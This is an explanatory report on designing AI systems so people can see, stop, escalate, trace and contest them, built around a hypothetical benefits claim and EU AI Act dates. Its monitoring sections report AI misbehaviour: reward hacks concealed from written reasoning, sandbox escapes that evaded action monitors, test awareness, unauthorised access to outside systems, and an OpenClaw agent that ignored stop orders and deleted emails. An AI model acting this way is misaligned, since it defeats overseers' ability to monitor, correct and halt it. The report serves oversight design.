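# Visibility, interruptibility, escalation, traceability and contestability as design requirements for governable AI systems

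## What the five properties are and why they are designed in

Visibility, interruptibility, escalation, traceability and contestability are five properties that let people govern an AI system after an organisation deploys it. Visibility is the ability to know which AI systems are running, who owns them and what they are doing now. Interruptibility is the ability to halt a system in time and leave it and the processes that depend on it in a safe state, where they do no further harm. Escalation is the transfer of a pending decision from an AI system to a person or body with more authority. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what happened, on what inputs and under whose authority. Contestability is the ability of affected people to challenge a decision and have it reviewed and corrected.

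These properties matter for two kinds of technology. Banks and public bodies have for years used systems that score or decide cases about people, such as a model that estimates whether a borrower will repay. AI agents are newer. They pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools as well as producing text. Each request an agent makes to outside software, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, is a tool call. Much of the added risk of agents comes from these calls, because an action like a bank transfer is hard to reverse, whereas a reader can ignore bad text.

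The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the Act's definitions. They include any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer is the organisation that uses it. A city that commissions its own software can be both. Two other roles recur in the field. An overseer is a person with the task and authority to watch, correct or stop an AI system, and a decision subject is a person affected by a decision that an AI system made or helped to make.

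### A benefits claim and three agents

In a hypothetical case, a part-time cleaner applies to renew their housing support from the city. The customer service department's intake agent reads the form and payslips and turns them into a structured file. The benefits department's eligibility agent applies the rules to that file. The finance department's payments agent sends or cancels the money.

The cleaner's payslip shows €900 a month, but the intake agent records €900 a week, or about €3,900 a month. The eligibility agent applies the income limit correctly to the wrong figure and refuses the claim. The payments agent then cancels the next transfer, and the cleaner cannot pay the rent, even though the eligibility and payments agents both worked as their departments intended.

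| Property | Question in the benefits case | Who mainly uses it | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Which agents are handling claims at this moment, and which department owns each? | Overseers, IT and security staff | Before and during an action |
| Interruptibility | Can someone stop the cancellation in time without freezing other people's rent? | Overseers | During |
| Escalation | Should a caseworker decide this claim, given that income has apparently quadrupled? | Caseworkers and their managers | Before the decision takes effect |
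| Traceability | Where did the €3,900 come from, and who authorised the agent to act on it? | Auditors, investigators, courts | After |
| Contestability | How does the cleaner get the wage corrected and the money restored? | Decision subjects and those who help them | Mostly after |

The last column simplifies a little. Auditors use traceability after the event, but it depends on records that the agents write while they work. A careful office would also let the cleaner object before the payments stop.

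### Control, oversight and meaningful human control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) found that management scholars and AI researchers often treat "control" and "oversight" as synonyms. It proposes separating the two by timing and level. Control is operational and happens before or during operation, as when an engineer fixes a limit in the software or a person watching in real time steps in. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of management and policy, and works by detecting failures, repairing them or giving someone a reason to prevent the next one. Under this distinction, a hard cap on what the payments agent can send in one transfer is control, while a monthly audit of refused claims and an appeal to a human reviewer are both oversight.

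Oversight meant to prevent harm also requires control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of anomaly detection, where nobody watches continuously but a person responds to alerts. If that person cannot hold back the next payment, the alert does not prevent harm.

Control is possible only if designers can say in advance what the system must not do, or if somebody can judge its behaviour quickly enough while it runs. Engineers can meet the first condition for a fuel injector because they can formalise the situations it will face, but they can hardly do so for a claim that arrives with a handwritten letter from a landlord. The usual answer is to put a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood are wary of this because some systems include a person only to tick a box, with no provision for that person's own judgement, and so only appear to be supervised.

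The boundary between control and oversight also depends on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. Management has to decide whether to treat it as a machine with separate oversight or as a single system with human control inside it, and document the choice. With that caveat, interruptibility and escalation are mostly forms of control, contestability is a form of oversight, and traceability mainly serves oversight. Visibility serves both, because it helps people control the system while it runs and review its behavior later.

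A different debate concerns whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for what an AI system does. The idea of meaningful human control comes from arguments about autonomous weapons, and the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven gave it two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, as mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not to humidity. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or works with the system must properly understand, morally and technically, what it does and can cause. Tracing differs from traceability, which a complete log satisfies even if no one understands the system that produced it.

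*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), from Delft University of Technology, tries to turn those conditions into something engineers can use, and proposes four properties. First, designers should explicitly define the morally loaded situations in which the system may operate, and the AI should stay within them. The city might allow its eligibility agent to handle routine renewals but no claim from someone fleeing domestic violence. Second, people and AI agents should work from compatible representations, so that the intake agent does not record gross pay as "income" while the caseworker reads it as net pay. Third, a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, so that a finance clerk would not have to answer for a refusal they could neither see nor change. Fourth, explicit links should connect the AI agents'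 actions to those of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The Delft group developed these properties through structured brainstorming across disciplines and illustrated them with automated cars and AI-based hiring. In the hiring scenario, software scores recorded interviews partly on facial expression and tone of voice, and neither the employer nor the candidate gets an explanation of the score. It is hard to see who could meet the tracing condition there. As stated, none of the four properties sets a numerical threshold that a system could fail to meet, so someone still has to turn them into requirements.

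*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) deals more closely with the workplace. Intervenability means that a user can step in temporarily, change what happens in one case or for a limited time, and then let the automation resume, whereas an emergency stop ends the process. The idea began with automated parking, where a driver might pause the car while small children walk past. Herrmann extends it to decisions about individual cases. For example, a caseworker could correct the cleaner's wage and have the eligibility agent assess the claim again. This requires changes to the AI, the technical infrastructure around it and the way the organisation works.

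Herrmann writes from human–computer interaction, the Delft group started from moral philosophy, and Manheim and Homewood draw on management studies and control theory. These different backgrounds probably explain some of the untidy overlap in their terms.

### What turns a property into a requirement

A team writes a design requirement down before building, gives it a threshold that a test can measure, and does not release a system that misses the threshold. A policy that caseworkers must "remain in control", by contrast, does not oblige anyone to build anything in particular. For the payments agent, one requirement might be that a duty officer can halt all outgoing transfers within 30 seconds, and that none of 50 trials leaves a claim marked as paid when the money has not left. For escalation, the city could use a seeded test, in which testers plant a known error in the workflow to measure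 whether anyone catches it. The requirement might be that, of 100 claims with a planted income error, at least 95 reach a caseworker before a refusal goes out. These figures are made up, but a real project needs figures like these and somebody who has to defend them.

European law has imposed design requirements for some time. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022), which discusses the draft AI Act, places the Act in a line that includes Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires data protection "by design and default". European law can also block a system's release. Under Recital 46 of the Act, in the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition, *CHAPTER III*, companies should market or use high-risk AI systems only if those systems comply with mandatory requirements.

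### The EU AI Act and its dates

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, describes two ways a system can become high-risk. It can qualify through product safety law, for instance as a safety component of a regulated product, or because its use is listed in Annex III.

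For high-risk systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter III* lists requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's site, makes oversight a design requirement. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Before release, they must identify the necessary measures and either build them in or leave them for the deployer to put in place. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory text and reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes among these measures operational limits that the system itself cannot override. *Article 26*, as summarised on the European Commission's site, requires deployers to provide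 competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and tell people when AI helps make decisions about them.

However, Article 14 sets no measurable threshold. Its operative words are "effectively" and "as appropriate and proportionate". Technical standards are meant to supply that threshold, and a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament timeline, by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

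The three agents in the benefits case do not all fall into the same risk category. *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. *Recital 58*, on the same site, explains that these uses are included because claimants typically depend on this support and are vulnerable in relation to the authority. The eligibility agent is therefore high-risk, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* page makes clear that it would remain so if it only made recommendations to a case handler.

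The intake agent is a harder case. A tool that only decides which official should assess a claim is outside the category, and the Commission exempts tools that summarise medical reports or translate applications. But it exempts summaries on the basis that a case handler reviews the relevant information before deciding. In the cleaner's case the file goes straight to another agent, so that reasoning does not obviously apply. None of the Commission's benefits examples concerns an agent that only pays out, but the wording of Annex III appears to exclude such an agent and to include one that can itself suspend or reclaim money.

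None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Cooley counts these as delays of 16 and 12 months. A system in service before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, if the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The city therefore has until August 2030 if it launches its eligibility agent in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, but must comply from the first day if it launches in January 2028.

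### Whether to build the properties in from the start

The delay is evidence for the case against early requirements. In the recitals to the 2026 regulation, the European Union legislators concede that late standards and late national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the old date risked a significant rise in costs. They give no figures for either point. The episode supports only the fairly narrow claim that it is expensive to impose requirements before anyone has settled how to test them.

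A more serious worry is that designers of a new system will guess wrongly, because they do not know which failures will matter. They may spend months on an approval screen for large payments and then discover that the real damage comes from small, mistaken refusals. Manheim and Homewood argue that designing controls to limit a system's failures becomes impossible if the context changes or nobody has constrained what the system may do. Herrmann expects people to learn where intervention is useful by intervening, and adds that if they have to intervene routinely, the organisation would do better to reconfigure or replace the AI.

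The five properties should be designed in because some omissions cannot be fixed later. If the intake agent did not save the payslip it read and the figure it extracted, the city cannot recreate that record in March for a refusal in January. Running the agent again may not help, since the model may have changed and can give a different answer to the same input. Shared credentials cause a similar problem. If the payments agent and six finance clerks all log in through one account, the city can issue separate accounts tomorrow, but last year's transfers will still be recorded under one name. A deployer that bought its agents from a provider may not be able to add a missing pause function or log at all.

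So the first version should include any feature that would not help with past claims if it were added later. These features include separate credentials for each agent, a claim number that all three agents carry, and a pause between decision and payment. The credentials and claim number let the city assemble a trace, the linked record of every step, tool call and approval in one task. The income jump that triggers escalation, the share of refusals that a person samples and the layout of the caseworker's screen can all start as guesses, but learning from those guesses depends on the early work. In one of Herrmann's examples, a plant operator who suspects that a pump alarm is too sensitive raises its threshold and checks the new setting against past failures, which is possible only because the plant kept the old cases.

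## Visibility of AI systems and their actions

The city in the benefits case could lack visibility even if all three of its agents keep logs. If each department bought its own agent, there may be no list of all three and no screen on which to follow one claim from the payslip to the cancelled transfer. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three measures against such gaps. Agent identifiers tell other people and systems that they are dealing with an AI agent, and possibly who runs it. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that somebody can block or investigate a bad action. Activity logs keep inputs and outputs for later study. More informative versions of each measure are usually more intrusive.

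Companies have since adopted parts of the proposal. Newer models also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives overseers a source of information that hardly existed in early 2024. Overseers can now use that reasoning alongside an inventory of systems and live observation of what those systems do. The inventory has to come first, because overseers cannot monitor an agent they do not know about.

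### Inventories, agent cards and owners

An inventory records which AI systems an organisation runs, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Nearly all of the ten governance practitioners and experts interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) treated an inventory as the precondition for everything else. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said. Some companies already had thousands of agents, because low-code tools let employees build them without programming. Elsayed and Jones both work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so a finding that companies need inventories suits their employer. Ten interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but the failures the interviewees described are specific enough to check.

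One of these failures concerns access rights, because an agent in a company usually runs with the rights of the person who created it. An interviewee in healthcare said that if a colleague with access to patient records built an agent and shared it, anyone who used the agent could get at the records. The same could happen in the city if a benefits manager with access to medical files built an agent and shared it with the front desk. A list of agent names would not show that front-desk staff could now get at those files.

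The interviewees therefore wanted an agent card for each entry, a standard description similar to a nutrition label. The card lists the agent's owner, developer, risk assessment, inputs and outputs, the tools and other agents it can reach, and how far it may act alone. It should also contain evidence of least privilege, meaning that the agent has only the access its task requires. The organisation can use the connections on the cards to draw a dependency graph. In the benefits case, the graph would show that a change to the intake agent's output reaches the payments agent in two steps, which the finance department might otherwise learn only when transfers start to fail.

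A card filled in by hand describes the agent as it was on the day of approval. Elsayed and Jones recommend generating cards automatically from the platform the agent runs on and adding test results as they come in. They built a prototype card for a security-monitoring agent but report no test of whether it helped anyone find a problem. In their survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance, 80.2% rated automated safeguards that block policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails.

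Interviewees also feared agents that keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear human owner to shut them down. Naming an owner on a card helps only if that person can change the agent or switch it off, and if a new owner is named when they leave. For the city's older scoring models, the owner may be the hardest field to fill in, because the analyst who built a model in 2015 may have left.

### A unique identity for each running agent

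An inventory entry describes an agent, and an identity ties a running process to that entry. If the city starts 20 copies of its intake agent, each copy needs its own identifier as well as a link to the shared entry. Otherwise an overseer who sees one copy misreading payslips cannot tell which one to stop.

Large vendors have taken up agent identifiers more visibly than any other part of the 2024 proposal. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) traces the developments. In May 2025 Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents identities in its access-management system, and it opened a public preview that November. Amazon made its agent platform AgentCore generally available in October 2025. Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents find one another and share tasks, reached version 1.0 in April 2026 and is supported by more than 150 organisations. Agentverse,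 an open platform, had registered over 36,000 agents by March 2026.

These identities mostly work only on the platform that issued them. Dey and Viradecha describe the big vendors' identity systems as proprietary and consider it an open problem whether an agent created on one platform can prove its identity on another. If the city's intake agent runs on Microsoft's platform and its payments agent on Amazon's, the city has to maintain the link between the two identities itself. Registries are also limited because they contain only the agents that somebody registered.

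### Finding agents that nobody registered

Employees often use AI tools without approval, a practice known as shadow AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Unapproved agents are harder to detect than unapproved chatbots. An agent can be a script of a few dozen lines, which has no installer and so does not appear in a list of installed software. Network monitoring shows an encrypted connection but not which program opened it.

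Behaviour alone does not reliably identify an agent. An agent typically holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but so does the ordinary installation of a software package. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. A rule based only on processes and connections cannot tell the two apart.

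Agent Detector, an open-source tool for Windows, first identifies which service a program connects to, using a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 addresses of AI services. It then checks whether the same program also runs commands. The tool scans once an hour and never reads prompts or file contents. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice that they must acknowledge, but does not block the agent.

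To test it, Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that were not full agents, and 9 harmless workloads on one laptop, and repeated everything five times. Most of the synthetic agents kept a connection open to a real AI service, with an invalid key so that no data or money changed hands, and ran a harmless command every few seconds. Three of the harmless workloads were behavioural twins. The researchers compared the tool with a detector that knows only program names and with two behavioural rules. These are the results in the majority of the five runs:

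| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule for scripting programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behavioural rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score overstates the tool's reliability, as Canale and Soulis point out. The tool found two of the 12 agents in only three runs out of five. An earlier version had flagged one of the harmless workloads, and the next had missed four agents. The researchers corrected both faults and then tested on the same cases, so those five cases can't show how well the tool would work on new ones. With only 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the share it finds is 74% to 100%.

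A city can learn more from the detector's failures than from its score. The detector missed an agent that reached its model through an unknown relay, an agent that ran for five seconds between scans, and an agent inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop. It also lost track of long connections. Many AI providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector has to find the provider's name in the computer's temporary record of recent lookups. The researchers ran long-lived agents on four such providers, three times each, for six minutes. All the agents stayed connected, but after 295 seconds the detector could not attribute any of their connections. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that opens one connection in the morning and keeps it open.

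Agents that run in the cloud leave no trace on a laptop, and Canale and Soulis exclude them. The detector would also miss an old scoring model that does not call a language model, even one that decides thousands of claims a year.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

Comparing two incomplete lists of agents can help to roughly estimate how many agents are on neither. Ecologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second batch and count how many are already marked.

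Suppose a network scan in the city finds 120 agents, purchase records show 90, and 60 appear in both. The scan found 60 of the 90 purchased agents, or two-thirds. If it also finds two-thirds of all other agents, its 120 finds are two-thirds of the total:

Estimated total = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180

The city knows of 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents, so its coverage is 150/180, or about 83%. The remaining 30 would be on neither list.

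The estimate depends on a scan being as likely to find an agent without a purchase record as one with a record, which is probably not the case. A commercial product has an invoice, an installer and a recognisable name, while a script that an employee wrote and runs on a free account has none of these. The scan therefore tends to miss the same agents that are missing from the purchase records.

The scan found 60 agents without a purchase record. If it finds a share *p* of such agents, there are 60/*p* of them and 90 + 60/*p* agents in total. The estimate of 180 uses a *p* of two-thirds. In 40 scans at random moments, Canale and Soulis detected an intermittently working agent 15 times, or 37.5%. If that were the scan's success rate for all unpurchased agents, there would be 160 of them and 250 agents in total, and the city's coverage would fall from 83% to 60%. Repeated scans would raise *p*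 for an intermittent agent, but not for one inside a virtual machine that the scanner never detects. If there were 100 agents of that kind, the estimate would still be 180, but the true total would be 280.

The estimated total can also come out too high if few agents appear in both lists. This happens when the city buys many cloud agents that a scan of laptops cannot reach, or when an agent has a different name in each list and nobody matches the two entries.

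A third list, such as the accounts that have requested access keys for AI services, partly checks the assumption. A seeded test is a more direct check. The IT department could install 20 harmless, unregistered agents of different kinds, including short-lived scripts, and count how many the scan finds. This measures *p* for those kinds of agents, but not for kinds left out of the test.

A search can fail in the same way when a company looks for incidents only among agents it already knows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the company believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. The search found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems, but it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.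 Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an evaluation organisation, and found a fourth case, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Reading the first 141,000 more carefully would not have revealed the fourth case, because the mistake was in choosing which transcripts to search.

### Watching agents while they work

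Live observation of an agent starts with monitoring events, which record at least the time, the agent's identity, the operation, the system it acted on and the result. The practitioners in Elsayed and Jones's study also wanted events to show which user the agent was working for, how it had logged in and which permissions were active at that moment. Without a record of the permissions, an overseer can see that an agent opened a medical file but not whether it should have been able to.

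Agents from different vendors need to describe these events in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software, has conventions for generative AI that define common field names. The fields cover the kind of operation (such as calling a model, running a tool or invoking an agent), the model's name, the amount of input and output text, and the names of the agent and tool.

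The standard's basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Every span carries its own identifier, the identifier of the operation that started it (its parent) and a trace identifier that it shares with all other spans in the task. Monitoring software uses these to reassemble the whole task as a tree. For the cleaner's claim, with invented durations, the result might look like this:

| Span | Operation | Parent | Duration | Result |
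|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Intake agent processes the application | None | 9 s | Completed |
| B | Model extracts income from the payslip | A | 4 s | Completed |
| C | Eligibility agent assesses the file | A | 3 s | Completed: refused |
| D | Tool compares income with the limit | C | 0.1 s | Completed: over limit |
| E | Payments agent cancels the next transfer | C | 1 s | Completed |

This tree shows no sign of a problem because every operation finished on time and without a technical error. The mistake is in the output of span B, where €900 a month became €900 a week. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts and outputs by default because they can be long and may contain personal data. The city would have to choose to record the extracted income and accept some loss of privacy.

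The tree also depends on each agent passing the trace identifier to the next. If the intake agent drops a file into a shared folder without the identifier, the eligibility agent starts a new trace and the link to the payslip is lost. Similarly, a caseworker's approval enters the trace only if developers make the approval screen write a span for it.

Software raises alerts by comparing events with an expectation, which in the simplest case is a fixed rule. For example, the city could hold a claim if the recorded income has more than doubled since the last renewal and no caseworker has opened the file. This rule would have caught the cleaner's case before the cancellation. Statistical alerts compare groups of events, such as today's refusal rate with the usual rate for that weekday. They would miss a single case like the cleaner's, but might reveal that the intake agent misreads every payslip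 from a particular employer. They also suit older scoring systems, where a sudden shift in the distribution of scores often means the input data has changed.

Neither approach works well when an agent does something harmful that nobody foresaw, so developers use AI models as monitors. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one advanced agent now typically reviews another's actions and reasoning. Reviewing everything this way is expensive, so companies work in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers the company uses to monitor its own internal agents. The first layer consists of activation probes, which read signals from inside the model. Next come a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and then people respond. In Anthropic's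 wider search for incidents, a first scan for signs such as public internet addresses cut 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those, which were still too many for a human team to read.

Teams need to know how often a monitor misses problems before they can interpret a day without alerts. When AISI built a monitor for cheating in its tests, it adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples that staff had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. AISI reports the number of detections as a lower bound. The city could also estimate how many errors its monitor misses and adjust its count. If the monitor catches 8 out of 10 planted errors and correctly flags 40 claims in a month, the real number of claims with errors is probably nearer 50.

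Even organisations that specialise in testing AI have added live monitoring late. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, far outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI introduced real-time monitoring of test runs before resuming. Smaller platforms may not offer live monitoring. When Dey and Viradecha audited Agentverse in early 2026, developers could get an agent's latest log entries only by requesting them repeatedly. The platform had no live stream or search, and kept logs only for a short rolling window.

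Telemetry of this kind usually goes to the IT department, but the caseworker is best placed to notice a wrong wage. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified visible thoughts, plans and actions as one of six recurring design patterns. This visibility lets users follow the agent step by step and notice unsafe behaviour, provided the display has enough detail to be useful without overwhelming them. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because customers like it, but few show whether the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the agent, is still intact. Feng and colleagues propose that regulators start with features like sandbox status, which developers have little commercial reason to build.

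### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or make a tool call. This text can expose a problem that the action log does not show. For example, the intake agent might write that the payslip does not state a pay period and that it will assume weekly pay, while the log shows only a successful extraction. A monitor that reads the reasoning can send the claim to a caseworker before the wrong income reaches the eligibility agent. The practitioners in Elsayed and Jones's study valued traces that include such reasoning more than ordinary logs, and one called them a "gold-mine" for debugging.

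However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its action. The model may be able to do the task without writing down anything relevant, or to control what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses these two abilities as indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved with base models that predict text better and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and training on text from other models could both increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

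Google has published an example of how training can cause the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not work. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacks became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

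A monitor that relied on the reasoning would therefore have had evidence of about 89 out of 100 shortcuts at the start and 64 at the end. Somebody who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was behaving better. The penalty probably did more to stop the model writing about shortcuts than to stop it taking them. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, which supports this explanation. This was one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

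Under that policy, a deployer such as the city should probably refuse if its vendor offers to retrain the intake agent so that its reasoning contains fewer alarming statements. Training on whether the extracted wage is correct would be better.

### Evidence that monitoring is getting harder

In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a broad assessment by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. It concluded that current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode unless developers act. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, judged that existing techniques still largely worked for the systems of the time, but identified more than twenty ways in which they could degrade. It warned that some losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely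 measure the relevant properties. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores higher than all current models on a test of control over written reasoning. The test did not exist when Google released the model.

By December AISI had measured properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than expected. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model that AISI had tested managed problems of about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens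 of thousands of words. AISI has no figure for how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

If reasoning becomes less informative, overseers have to rely more on actions, and the experts whom AISI interviewed disagreed about whether that would be enough. In another of the December experiments, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated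 actions.

These results suggest that an action monitor that worked on last year's model needs retesting when the vendor upgrades. The 45% miss rate can't be assumed to apply to errors in a benefits office, where nobody instructs the agents to escape and the sandbox would presumably be stronger. The city can also make its most important checks independent of a monitor's judgement. For example, a rule that holds any cancellation after a sharp jump in recorded income works the same way whether or not the agent's reasoning is honest.

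### Models that suspect a test

A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in daily use, which further complicates testing a monitor or an agent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. This awareness may show in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity.

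AISI reported in December that, in 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic's figure for the model, 43%, measures something narrower, the share of transcripts in which readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. A second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic counted those with a score of 6 or more. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%.

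Neither percentage shows whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating the direction or size of the effect, without which it is difficult to say how far to discount a good test result. A model that often suspects it is being tested but behaves the same regardless would be less worrying than one that rarely suspects a test but behaves completely differently when it does.

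This affects how the city designs seeded tests. A claim from "Test Person" with a wage of exactly €1,000 is easy to recognise as a test. Testers could instead alter one figure in a copy of a real past claim, mix the copy into the day's ordinary work and block the payment later in the process. They could then compare how the agent treats planted claims and similar real ones. Tests of the older scoring models do not need this precaution, because a fixed formula gives the same score to the same input whether or not anyone is testing it.

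## Interruptibility and how a working stop is built

Suppose a monitor shows the city's payments agent cancelling rent transfers for people who still qualify, and a duty officer has to stop it. The order must come from somebody entitled to give it, reach the running software, cut off the right part of it and leave the unfinished payments in a state staff can sort out. Somebody must then decide when the agent may start again. Each of these steps can fail, and several did in 2026.

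### Stop messages and the OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent to go through her email inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source tool that lets people use a messaging app to direct an agent running on their own computer. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed.

In the posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue said this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the tool condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. Her original instruction was lost, and the agent started deleting.

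At 6:00 pm Yue asked the OpenClaw agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands to clear out old messages. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

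OpenClaw already recognised some phrases as stop commands, and test release 2026.2.24 added more, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The software compares the whole message with its list, so a longer message does not halt the agent just because it contains the word "stop". Two of Yue's three orders would now work, but "Stop don't do anything" presumably still would not.

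### Why a stop should work outside the model

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. When the payments agent cancels a transfer, the model only writes a request, and the program sends it to the bank. A stop message reaches the model as more text. To obey, the model must still have the message in its context, give it priority over the task and write something other than the next request, and models do not always comply.

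The program is ordinary software, so if the duty officer withdraws its access to the bank, the next request fails whatever the model writes. OpenClaw's stop phrases work similarly, since software recognises them without relying on the model to interpret them.

A stop outside the model also allows a proper check on who is giving the order. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. The city's stop command should therefore require a login that the agent cannot evaluate or bypass.

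### What a stop cuts

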